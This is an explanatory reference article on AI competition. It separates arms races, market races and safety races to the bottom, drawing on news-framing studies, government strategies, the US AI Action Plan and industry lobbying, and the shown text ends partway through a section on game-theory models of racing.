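# Arms race, market race, race to the bottom: what talk of an "AI race" runs together

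## Three kinds of race and how they are confused

"AI race" is a common name for the competition to develop artificial intelligence (AI), especially the large general-purpose models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek in China. Politicians, executives, soldiers and the industry's critics use the phrase to mean different things. Some mean that the United States and China are arming against each other. Others mean that a few companies are competing for customers. Still others worry that developers skimp on safety because they fear that taking care would make them fall behind.

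The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two "barely controlled AI races", one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. The version of his essay in The Free Press, an American news site, also counts two races and names five American companies, but its next sentence refers to "the competitors in this race", as if there were one. The slip does little harm there, but the same confusion does more when people recommend for rival states what suits rival companies, or the reverse, because both contests are called races.

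### Arms race, market race, race to the bottom

An arms race is two or more rival states building up military power in response to each other, faster than they otherwise would. A state that re-equips its army every ten years whatever its neighbours do is not in one. The standard example is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War, when each built battleships in response to the other. The American and Soviet build-up of nuclear missiles is another. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington policy institute, points out that anyone could tell who led those races by counting ships or missiles, and that AI has no such count. He also denies that AI competition is an arms race at all, since AI is "a software tool and not easily made lethal". The war in Ukraine makes it hard to maintain that AI is not easily made lethal. Arbel and Tokson (2026) report in *The AI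 Race Isn't Real* that both armies there fly drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. An arms race in military AI is therefore possible. Whether one is under way depends on budgets and contracts, and the defence analyst Paul Scharre, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, thinks "adoption competition" is the better name.

States can fall into an arms race that none of them wants. No court or police force stands above them, so each must protect itself, and most of what a state does to protect itself also frightens its neighbours, since missiles that deter an attack can also be used in one. Suppose a state buys more missiles purely out of fear. Its neighbour sees the missiles but not the motive, so it buys some too. The first state takes this as proof that its fear was justified and buys again. Both end up poorer and less secure than they began. Scholars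 of international relations call this the security dilemma. AI may make it worse because, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, it "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Two governments can then enter a confrontation each believing it would win.

In a market race, firms under a common legal order compete to be first or best with a product, for revenue and market share. That shared legal order accounts for much of the difference from an arms race. Even hostile rivals use the same courts, pay tax to the same treasury, and may not destroy each other's data centres. The loser goes bankrupt or finds a buyer, its engineers take other jobs, and its customers switch suppliers. Rivalry is still fierce among the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models of their time. The Bennett School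 of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) describes it as "something close to a zero-sum game", meaning that one company's gain in market share is another's loss. That description fits only the sellers. Buyers usually benefit from a price war, whereas people living where two armies fight are harmed. An American and a Chinese developer competing for the same customers are a harder case, since no single court binds them both in full.

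In a safety race to the bottom, rivals each reduce their safety effort because the others do, until all have less of it than they would choose together. Suppose four developers would each like to test a new model for six months before release, and would do so if the other three did. One runs short of money and tests for four months. The others follow so as not to launch last, and then one of them tries three. Within a couple of years all four test for a month. None has gained on the others, because they all sped up alike, and all four think a month is too little. This is a race to the bottom because they all regret the result. If they had cut testing because they found that a month was enough, they would only have been avoiding wasted money.

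The name "race to the bottom" misleadingly suggests a third contest with its own contestants. States and firms can both fall into a race to the bottom while competing over something else, but they can also compete without doing so. Airlines compete hard, yet flying is statistically the safest way to travel, according to Martha Lane Fox, an entrepreneur who sits in the House of Lords. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* quotes her crediting decades of "shared vigilance, operational discipline and institutional learning". "Capability race" is a useful neutral term for competition to build more powerful AI systems, whatever happens to safety effort.

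| | Arms race | Market race | Safety race to the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who competes | Rival states | Firms | States or firms that already compete over something else |
| The prize | Military superiority, or at least not being at an enemy's mercy | Revenue and market share | None of its own; each saves time or money, and the relative gain vanishes once the others copy it |
| Is there a finish line? | No, unless one side gets far enough ahead to dominate the other for good | Rarely, though a launch date or a near-monopoly can look like one | No, only a floor where no safety effort is left to cut |
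| What holding back costs | Exposure to coercion or defeat | Customers, investors and staff; at worst, bankruptcy | The careful party loses ground and may still suffer from the others' accidents |
| Can a common authority bind the rivals? | No; treaties rest on consent and inspection | Yes within one country, only partly across borders | Yes for firms in one country, no for states |
| Usual remedy | Deterrence, arms-control treaties, verification | Competition law and consumer protection | Minimum standards for everyone, with inspection and liability |

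Confusing the races does the most harm in the bottom row, because some of the remedies conflict. An agreement between two governments to build fewer missiles is arms control, but an agreement between two dominant companies to make less of their product may break competition law. A government that believes it is in an arms race will want one or two national champions and will be reluctant to enforce that law against them. The Bennett School essay, however, calls enforcement essential to a country's economic security, because a concentrated market leaves buyers exposed when a supplier fails.

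The military and corporate races can reasonably be discussed together. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) puts both under the heading "AI Race", because nations and corporations alike "feel they must rapidly build and deploy AIs", and because taking part can serve each one's short-term interest while leaving everybody worse off. The races do share that structure, but they differ greatly in who could enforce an agreement among the competitors and in what the loser stands to lose.

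### Finish lines and build-ups

People also use "race" both for contests with a finish line and for contests without one, whoever the competitors are. The contest to land people on the Moon had a finish line, like a hundred-metre sprint, and ended in 1969. An arms race in the usual sense has none, so a navy that led in 1908 had to build again in 1909 to keep its lead.

What a sensible competitor does depends on which sense of "race" applies. In a race with a finish line, only the order of arrival counts, so a lead of one day is as good as a lead of a year. It can be rational to use up all one's resources before the line, since there is nothing afterwards to save them for. In an open-ended build-up, a lead is worth whatever its holder can do with it while it lasts, and a competitor who uses up everything early gets overtaken.

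The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that AI competition is of the open-ended kind and that the White House's AI Action Plan is wrong to liken it to the Moon race. In their view, military AI is a continuing accumulation of dangerous capabilities. They argue that the only lasting way to "win" would be to conquer the other side, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it into permanent submission, and they want anyone who favours that to say so openly. Verity Harding, formerly head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, also denies that there is a finish line. Computer Weekly quotes her as saying that when leaders believe in one that nobody can locate, "the only rule is 'don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up'". Harding also recommends the space race as a model, but for the diplomacy that turned a dangerous rivalry into a framework of rules.

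*The Great AI Game*, a paper from the Austrian institute oiip, disagrees with them and holds that for the United States and China AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post". The best reason for thinking so is that AI systems can help build their successors. If each generation speeds up work on the next, a small lead might grow into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals permanently. Rendall and colleagues take this possibility seriously and think coding agents' current role in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of it. Arbel and Tokson doubt that the process would go that far, because returns to research usually diminish, chips and electricity would eventually limit the pace, and a rival whose own systems began to improve themselves would soon catch up.

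The disagreement depends on how fast capability grows. Suppose that some measure of capability doubles every *T* months and that the follower does exactly what the leader did, *L* months later. The leader's capability is then always 2^(*L*/*T*) times the follower's. With a lag of six months and a doubling time of twelve, the factor is about 1.4. With the same lag and a doubling time of one month, it is 64. So a follower can stay only six months behind and still have far less capable systems, and the prospect of its soon reaching the leader's current level is reassuring only if growth stays moderate. This calculation doesn't settle whether a factor of 64 on some scale would let a state disarm a nuclear power. A finish line of this sort is a forecast about how quickly machines will improve machines, and calling the competition a race doesn't make that forecast more likely.

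### Talk of a race

People can also talk of a race that is not happening, or is happening on a smaller scale than they suppose. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh drew this distinction early in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), where they assessed the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual competitive race to develop AI. The risks they considered included corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They thought the narrative reflected "real shifts in strategy", since industry research groups were competing for a limited pool of talented researchers and states such as China were announcing ambitious goals for global leadership. The competition for researchers is a market race, while the goals for leadership are a national ambition that may or may not be military. They also considered what AI researchers themselves could do, and how to describe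 the rush to build AI in a way that encourages collaboration.

Talk of a race should be kept apart from an actual race because the two call for different responses. Rivals in an actual race need an agreement they can check, whereas better information or a better metaphor might be enough if the trouble is the talk. Writers who draw this distinction do not always keep to it. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethics guidelines for AI, cites Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh and then asserts that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes technical precautions less likely. That may be true, but the claim that talk alone has this effect needs evidence that somebody decided differently because of the talk. Arbel and Tokson at least supply a mechanism, the security dilemma again. Officials who believe in a race spend more, the spending looks hostile from abroad, and the other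 side's reply seems to confirm the belief.

Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, argues on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet that plenty of people are building AI as fast as they can, but that this doesn't show going fast is in their interest. She compares them to a room of champions playing furious chess when all the prizes are for checkers. The champions are not in a chess tournament, even though they are playing chess. People use the race to justify imposing large burdens on others, and to justify giving up on coordination because they assume their rivals are immovably committed to winning. These justifications hold only if the incentives reward speed. She suggests thinking of cities that compete to drag wooden horses through their own gates, without knowing whether treasure or enemy soldiers are inside.

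The fullest recent criticism of the metaphor is *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, an anthology by Harding, Turobov and colleagues (2026). It grew out of a January meeting at Jesus College, Cambridge, and was published on 29 June. Its contributors include Kono Taro, a former Japanese foreign minister, the president of the MacArthur Foundation and the two special envoys for the Paris AI summit. Together they argue that the arms-race framing is dangerous less because it is inaccurate than because it can bring about what it describes. Not all of them play down the competition. Harding thinks rivalry between nations over AI is inevitable, and Kono warns from Japan's experience that middle-sized powers lose influence when they grow complacent about technology.

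According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's summary of *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay by Sir Lawrence Freedman, emeritus professor of war studies at King's College London, sets the AI race in its history and shows how states can get locked in competitions that domestic pressures drive as much as real geopolitical need does. On the strict definition of an arms race, a build-up is a response to a rival. If it is also partly a response to pressure at home, a rival's restraint will remove only part of the reason for it, and a government that offers to slow down may find that the other side does not, for reasons that have little to do with hostility. Lewis similarly notes that people usually declare an arms race to press for more spending or to criticise whoever is in office. With AI, some of the domestic pressure may come from companies in a market race of their own.

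### The three conflations

Conflating two kinds of race here means using a premise that is true of one to support a conclusion about the other. Each conflation below is an inference with a missing premise. That premise may be true, but anyone drawing the inference has to state it and give evidence for it, and people can skip that step because both kinds are called a "race".

Competition between companies does not by itself show that their country is in an arms race. Suppose two software companies in the same city, Alder and Birch, spend a year outbidding each other for engineers. A minister cites their spending as proof of an arms race with a neighbouring country and asks parliament to exempt both companies from inspection. To prove this, the minister needs to show that the companies' products add to the country's military power and that the neighbour is building up its military in response.

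Something similar happened in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in AI research because AI labs were "locked in an out-of-control race". *Reimagining Democracy's Defense* (2023) recounts that American senators and chief executives replied that the United States should "step up" its arms race against China, answering a complaint about companies with an argument about a country. The Bennett School essay calls it "tempting, although misleading, to project the corporate battle to the nation state stage". A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people) is in practice between companies mostly based in the United States, and that many prominent people who talk of a race with China stand to profit from the talk. The charge about motives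 may be fair, but these people could still be right about a race with China.

There is a case for the missing premise. OpenAI, an interested party, argues in a paper on international security that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic strength have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. Its example is the marine chronometer, a clock that let ships fix their longitude, which was made for commercial navigation and transformed naval warfare. This is decent support for the idea that a commercial lead can become a military one over the long run. It does not show that the conversion is quick, or that a rival state is arming in reply, which every definition of an arms race requires.

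The inference from "we are first" to "we are safe" assumes that the lead will last long enough to be turned into protection and that rivals will do nothing dangerous in the meantime. For example, a government laboratory might finish a program that finds security flaws in software eight months before anyone else, and its director might announce that the nation's networks are now secure. But if the program finds flaws faster than hospitals and power companies can repair them, many will remain when a rival gets the same program in the ninth month.

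With very advanced AI, the argument that coming first brings safety needs a third premise, that the winner can control what it has built. Rendall and colleagues divide the dangers of racing to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, into being overtaken by a rival, setting off a war, and losing control of the AI. Coming first protects only against being overtaken, and it may increase the danger of war. Some analysts fear that AI could locate an enemy's missile submarines or make a leak-proof missile defence possible, so that a nuclear power could no longer deter an attack. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite for the opposing view, argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. But the fear of losing a deterrent may endanger the leading state as much as an actual loss would, because a state that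 expects to lose its deterrent next year has a reason to strike this year, even if that expectation is wrong. Coming first would make a state safe if it gained a decisive strategic advantage and its AI reliably obeyed it, so the argument depends largely on whether both are attainable.

A race between developers does not by itself show that they are cutting corners, or that they must be allowed to, though opposite camps draw these conclusions from it. Suppose two companies each release a new model every two months. A journalist infers that neither can be testing properly. A lobbyist for one of them infers from the same schedule that the law should drop its testing requirement, since the competitor will not wait. Both inferences depend on how long the tests take, which neither person has asked. If the tests take three days and run on a copy of the model while the engineers carry on with other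 work, the release schedule is neither evidence of poor testing nor a reason to drop the requirement.

Both assume a steep speed-safety trade-off, meaning that a developer gives up a lot of progress for each unit of safety effort. The loss can be large, small or nil, and it surely differs from one precaution to another. Careful writers make the assumption too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) at least flag it in *Against racing to AGI*, calling it a "central assumption" of their arguments that racing increases various risks, because rapid development threatens the possibility of cautious development. Arbel and Tokson go further and claim that "speed is incompatible with caution". This cannot be true in general, and the rest of their article does not need it. They expect that without a policy of racing, developers under "normal competitive pressures" would still find time to test and to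 build in safeguards, if only to avoid liability. So on their view too, competition alone does not determine how careful a developer is. Much also depends on the consequences developers face for carelessness, which courts and regulators can change.

The permissive conclusion requires more than a steep trade-off. Falling behind must also do more harm than cutting corners, and rivals must be unwilling to slow down even if asked. Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of defense, made the comparison of harms explicit when he ordered AI into a range of military systems. Arbel and Tokson quote him as declaring that "Speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the match between what an AI system does and what people want of it. To his credit, he stated the premise openly, so people can dispute it. But he was talking about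 weapons and armies. A company that uses his argument to avoid testing a consumer product has to show that the comparison holds in its own case, with its own rivals and its own possible accidents.

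## What speeches, policy papers and lobbying say

Speeches that draw conclusions about countries from facts about companies are easy to find, but it is harder to tell how common they are or what the speakers want from them. Several groups of researchers have tried to find out by collecting newspaper articles, strategy papers and lobbying material. A few short passages also show the confusion clearly and are worth reading sentence by sentence.

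### Races in the news

*Mainframes*, a 2020 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was an early count of how often and why writers describe AI development as a race between two or more actors. It searched more than 4,000 articles published from 2012 to 2019 by Reuters, Foreign Affairs and the military news site Defense One, and noted whether each writer who described a race did so to explain the world, to urge a change or to criticise the idea itself. Most used it to explain the world. The Americans who most often used it to urge a change came from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department, which respectively sell, fund and buy military technology.

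Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, repeated the exercise for CSET on 7.9 million articles from 325 US news sources. Their program found 125,567 articles that mentioned AI, then searched them for the term near words such as "arms race", "battle" or "rivalry". It recorded 1,702 uses of this competition story, against 688 of a story about mass unemployment, 670 about an economic gold rush and 480 about killer robots. More than 95 per cent of the articles about AI contained none of these four stories, and many were plain financial reports.

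These counts don't distinguish an arms race from a market race, because the researchers put "arms race", "battle for talent" and "AI rivalry" in the same category. They acknowledge that the category covers business competition as well as geopolitics. PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which distribute company announcements, supplied 509 of the 1,702 uses, or about 30 per cent. Most of those announcements presumably concern products and customers. The popularity of the competition story is therefore poor evidence that the American press believed states were arming against each other.

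He and Heeks (2025) point out that "race" and "competition" can describe almost any rivalry, whereas "arms race" and "cold war" present the other country as a threat serious enough to justify exceptional measures. Scholars call this change of status securitisation. A government that thinks it is behind in an ordinary competition might spend more on universities, but one that thinks it faces a security threat may restrict exports, screen foreign investment and investigate its own scientists, as the United States has done. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* reviews 62 academic publications, along with policy documents from government agencies, congressional commissions and think tanks, and traces "AI cold war" to an October 2018 article in Wired. He and Heeks found the publications by searching for that phrase, so they can show how people defend and attack it but not how many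 people believe in it.

### What governments write in their strategies

Official strategies are better evidence of how governments see the competition. In *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* (the dangerous image of the "AI arms race"), Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025) summarise their study with the political scientist Daniel Lambach of 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union. They compared the papers with a simple picture of an arms race, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, each state acts as a single unit and wants security above everything, and the technology is a weapon.

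The policy papers fit this picture badly. All three powers wavered between wanting an advantage over the others and expecting gains for everyone, although the United States leaned most towards seeking an advantage. Each described itself as steering a network of companies, universities and public agencies, and each wanted growth and prestige as well as security. The papers do mention weapons, including AI-controlled "killer bees" in one Chinese document, but they mostly treat AI as a key technology for the whole economy.

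Schmid and colleagues propose the name "geopolitical innovation race" for this mixture of competition and cooperation. It describes the documents better than "arms race" does, but it is less helpful to someone deciding what to do, because it doesn't specify whether the commercial or the military part of the mixture matters more. Depending on which does, a government may have good reason to agree on common standards with its rival or to stop selling it chips. The government papers that the summary cites also date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT made AI a daily concern of politicians, and the summary notes that the American state and industry have drawn closer together since 2025.

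A larger study, *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026), covers 81 official documents from 2016 to mid-2023. It treats each power's documents as a story with a setting, characters and a plot. In the American story, the United States is a leader under challenge, trying to win or at least not lose. In the Chinese story, China is trying to catch up and become an AI superpower by 2030. In the European story, the EU hopes to be one leader among several, known for trustworthy AI.

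The same study found more than one contest. Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues think the danger of confrontation is greatest over chips, data and computing infrastructure, and lower over skilled people and research, where the three powers depend on one another. *The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races* (2025), a forum in the journal Geopolitics, describes overlapping rivalries in nuclear deterrence, cyber warfare and air warfare rather than a single AI arms race. Who is ahead may therefore depend on which contest is meant.

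Landwehr-Matlé and his co-authors also suggest that governments compete partly for status, as they once did over space travel. This would help explain why race talk persists where the military or commercial case is weak. A country that wants recognition as an AI power may pay for a national model even if its companies could buy a foreign one for less.

Both studies rely heavily on interpretation. *Narratives of “Tech Wars”* (Lambach, Landwehr-Matlé and Oppermann 2023), an early account of the method, explains that the documents seldom named the other powers, so the researchers had to work out from context whom a word such as "competitors" meant. All three read the same sample texts and revised their categories afterwards, but the finding that China sees the United States as the power to overtake still rests partly on such inferences. Lambach worked on both studies, so their agreement is weaker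 evidence than agreement between two unconnected teams would be.

The Chinese papers emphasize economic and social change over military uses, while the American ones focus more on military superiority. That could reflect a real difference in priorities, or only in what each government is willing to publish. Budgets and contracts are better evidence of priorities than strategy papers.

### What "winning" means in the AI Action Plan

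The White House's *Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, opens by claiming that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance in AI", as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The sentence doesn't specify whether dominance means selling to most customers in a market or being able to make other states obey, and foreign readers can't be expected to assume the milder meaning. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out, and she heard a Chinese participant complain that this line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

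In the next sentence, the White House predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain both economic and military benefits. "Ecosystem" is a business term for the suppliers, developers and customers around a product, so its size measures success in a market race. The most popular supplier may well set technical standards, because other firms want their products to work with it. But the military benefits need a separate argument, since a country could lead the world in chatbot sales and still have an army that uses AI badly. The plan joins "economic" and "military" with an "and", and does not explain how success in a market race would lead to success in an arms race.

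They then call on the United States and its allies to win this race as America won the space race, the comparison that Arbel and Tokson reject. But an ally's strength helps in an arms race, while its AI companies are competitors in a market race. South Korea is an American ally, and according to He and Heeks, its chief presidential adviser on AI wants the country to build everything from chips to models itself, and presents this as an offer to countries wary of both superpowers. Each sale would strengthen an ally and shrink the American share of the market, so whether it brings the United States nearer to winning depends on which race the White House meant.

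Officials had used "winning" differently a few years earlier, to mean reaching AGI before China. According to Transformer, important members of the Biden administration grew more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The ideas then popular in Washington were that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever reached it first. The main method for winning was to keep China from getting advanced chips.

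Under Trump, several senior advisers rejected the idea that AGI is imminent. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called it "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning the race means "the world runs on the American technology stack", that is, on American rather than Chinese chips, software and models. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares this kind of victory to securing oil rather than to building nuclear weapons.

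The two definitions recommend opposite policies on chips. Advanced chips help China reach AGI, so a race to AGI is a reason to withhold them. But refusing to sell chips pushes customers towards Chinese suppliers, which hurts America if winning means having the most users. Anthropic and Nvidia both favoured beating China, but each backed a policy that suited its own business. Anthropic asked for tighter export controls, whereas Nvidia, which makes chips, called such controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

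The administration did not clearly choose between them. Shortly before releasing the plan, it announced that Nvidia could again sell its H20 chips in China, despite calls for stricter controls, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* notes. The sales angered national security experts in Washington, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). Their anger makes sense if they were still using the older definition, or if they were simply worried about how the Chinese army would use the chips.

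Reaching AGI first seems to have become an additional reason for Biden's chip controls, which already had others, so the change between administrations was less neat than a switch from AGI to exports. The first sweeping controls came in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release and before most of the official concern about AGI. He and Heeks connect them with fears of Chinese cyber operations and military power, which would be reasons to restrict chips even if AGI never arrived.

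### "Speed wins"

Hegseth's order on military AI is about an arms race, or at least about preparing for one, but even here the argument moves between different kinds of race. Alexandr Wang had earlier offered a more careful version of the slogan "Speed wins". As chief executive of Scale AI, a supplier with large Pentagon contracts, he told a House subcommittee that the country able to "most rapidly and effectively integrate new technology into war-fighting wins". Wang had a commercial interest in saying this, but he did include "effectively", which matters because an army that quickly equips itself with systems that don't work has lost time and money.

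Hegseth's claim that slowness is riskier than "imperfect alignment" treats alignment as an extra that an army gives up speed to get. That may be true of some precautions, but others are part of what makes a weapon useful. A drone that sometimes attacks the wrong vehicles is both badly aligned and a bad weapon, so a commander who skips the test that would have found the fault gains nothing in the arms race. Hegseth's comparison works only for precautions that cause delay without making a system more reliable in use, and someone would have to identify those precautions before applying it.

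The order could also affect competition between American companies. The Pentagon buys AI from commercial suppliers, and He and Heeks mention multi-billion-dollar contracts with Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. If a buyer this large signals that speed matters more than alignment, suppliers may cut their testing to win contracts. That would be a race to the bottom on safety, and it could happen even if China is far behind. The order shows that an argument about foreign enemies can become a commercial incentive at home, but it does not show that any supplier has cut its testing in response.

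### The China argument in lobbying

*When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, is the fullest study of how companies use the idea of a race. Drawing on advertisements, testimony, submissions to government and campaign material from 2017 onwards, the study traces how technology companies used rivalry with China to support what they wanted from Washington. Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped to draw the early distinction between a race and talk of one, and Liu presented much of the study's material in the Transformer article.

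Technology companies have cited competition with China to argue for many different policies. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Scale AI and Palantir, which both sell to the armed forces, cited the Chinese threat to argue for a larger Pentagon AI budget. When the Trump administration invited comments on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including those for building data centres faster, using AI more in government and loosening copyright rules on training data. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* finds the same argument in disputes over competition law, data privacy and public subsidies.

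Some of these requests may be sensible, but each needs its own justification. To base its copyright request on competition with China, for example, OpenAI has to show that copyright rules significantly hold back American developers, that Chinese developers escape a similar burden, and that the resulting difference in their models matters to national power. Saying that there is a race establishes none of these points. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the fusion of economic and security goals a critical asset for American AI firms. A company that asks for a favour as a defender of the nation may get priority over other businesses that want one.

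SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024, would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. The campaign website stopsb1047.com, which received money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". To get from a duty on companies to a country losing its lead, the warning relies on at least two unstated claims: that the tests would delay American models long enough for Chinese developers to pass them, and that the country's position depends on this particular lead. Whether safety rules have such an effect is a large question of its own, which the website did not raise.

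In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, used this theme to argue against state laws in general. Its chief executive first objected to "a patchwork of uncoordinated state laws". This is a reasonable complaint about a market, since complying with fifty different laws costs a firm more than complying with one, but a single federal law could resolve it, however strict that law was. He then said that the patchwork would slow "American innovation", which presents the costs of certain companies as a loss for the nation. Finally, he said it would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". By this point the listener may feel that regulation is dangerous, although the only fault he found with the laws was that they differed from one another.

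It is harder to say how much such lobbying achieves. Samm Sacks calls it "an open secret in DC" that one can get anything done by attaching the word China to it. Transformer documents many personal and financial links between AI companies and the officials who make AI policy. These links show that the companies have access, but a policy that a company asked for might have been adopted anyway. For instance, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but the veto alone doesn't show whether the warnings about China influenced his decision. To measure the effect of race arguments, researchers would need to compare campaigns that used them with similar campaigns that did not.

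The Transformer article also has a declared interest. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation it lists among those that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. To its credit, the article makes the same criticism of people close to this funder as it does of opponents of regulation.

### Interested speakers can be right

Studies of race talk are good at showing who benefits from it. They don't show that there is no race, though some readers will conclude that. A locksmith profits from warning of burglars even when the burglars are real. Suppose a company would warn of a race with China whether or not there was one. Its warning is then equally likely in both cases, so hearing it should not change one's opinion. The company's motive is a reason to stop counting the warning as evidence, but not a reason to think the warning false. Judging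 whether there is a race takes other evidence, such as what China is actually building and buying.

A factual claim is easier to assess because people can check it. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his organisation needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch". That conclusion is stronger evidence against the claim than Altman's interest in the money, because the official was in a position to know something about the alleged project as well as the pitch. But it counts only against this claim by Altman, and is little evidence about China's programme today.

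Many of those who warn about China also seem to believe what they say, and Chinese official texts give them some reason to. In 2017 the State Council announced that it aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, and He and Heeks quote Chinese military lawmakers and experts who call AI-enabled combat capability "a focal point in major power competition". Transformer itself acknowledges that some advocates of the race story are true believers with legitimate concerns. Joanna Bryson and Helena Malikova reject the idea of a cold war between two AI superpowers, but according to the Hertie School's *Is there an AI cold war?* they too accept that some of the claims rest at least partly on genuine security concerns.

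Financial interest and conviction often go together, and it can be impossible for outsiders to separate them. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. His company benefits when Chinese competitors are short of chips, but he may also believe what he says. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired a government commission that warned of China's progress in AI. According to criticism reported by He and Heeks, he was meanwhile pursuing connections and investments in the Chinese AI industry. This looks bad, but he could fear China's government and still want shares in the companies it governs.

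A sincere person can still draw a faulty inference, however. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote, in an essay opposing safety regulation of AI, that "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China wins global dominance and the West does not. Suppose he is sincere and right. That risk is a good reason to watch what the Chinese army does with AI, and perhaps to spend more on one's own army. But it is a reason to let an American company release an untested model only if testing the model would help China towards that dominance, and his fear can't show that it would.

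## Game models of states and firms: when racing is the rational choice

People who defend racing often say they have no choice, because a rival will go ahead whatever they do. Whether they are right depends on what each side stands to gain and lose. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can be used to check this. A game model lists the players, their choices, and a number, called a payoff, for how good each outcome is for each player. A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only its own choice. In these terms, a player has no choice but to race if racing gives it a higher payoff than holding back, whatever the rival does.

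### Three games with the same two choices

Racing is the rational choice if the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, devised this game in 1950. Police question two suspects separately, and each can keep silent or betray the other. Each suspect does better by betraying, whatever the other does, yet if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had kept silent. *Against racing to AGI* identifies the claim that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma as a central assumption of people who favour racing, and disputes it.

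The main alternative to the prisoner's dilemma is the assurance game, or stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will help, but a hunter who expects the other to go after rabbits should do the same. Hunting the stag together and hunting rabbits separately are both equilibria. The first is better for both hunters, and they need only trust each other to reach it. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that it resembles a trust dilemma, their name for this game, more than a prisoner's dilemma.

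The same rivals can play both games. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, treats building nuclear weapons as a prisoner's dilemma and launching them as a stag hunt. In its example, a country that attacks a peaceful enemy loses 2 through retaliation, so it does better not to attack. If the enemy is going to attack anyway, attacking too reduces the country's expected loss from 5 to 4, because striking first may weaken the enemy's ability to retaliate.

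The following example and its numbers are invented for this reference. Two players each choose whether to race to build a powerful AI or to hold back. Winning is worth 10, losing to the rival 2, shared restraint 6 and catastrophe 0. A lone racer causes a catastrophe with probability *p* and otherwise wins. If both race, they cause a catastrophe with probability *q*. If they avoid one, each is equally likely to win, so each has an expected payoff of 6, the average of 10 and 2. The game is symmetric, so the table gives only one player's payoffs.

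| | Formula | *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| You race, the rival holds back | 10(1 − *p*) | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| You hold back, the rival races | 2(1 − *p*) | 1.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Both race | 6(1 − *q*) | 4.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Best reply to a rival who holds back | | Race | Hold back | Hold back |
| Best reply to a rival who races | | Race | Race | Hold back |
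| Name of the game | | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Restraint is always best |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by racing whether its rival holds back (a payoff of 8 rather than 6) or races (4.2 rather than 1.6). When both race, each gets 4.2 instead of the 6 they would get by both holding back. Either player acting alone can therefore say truthfully, "We have no choice but to race," though both would gain from an enforceable agreement to hold back.

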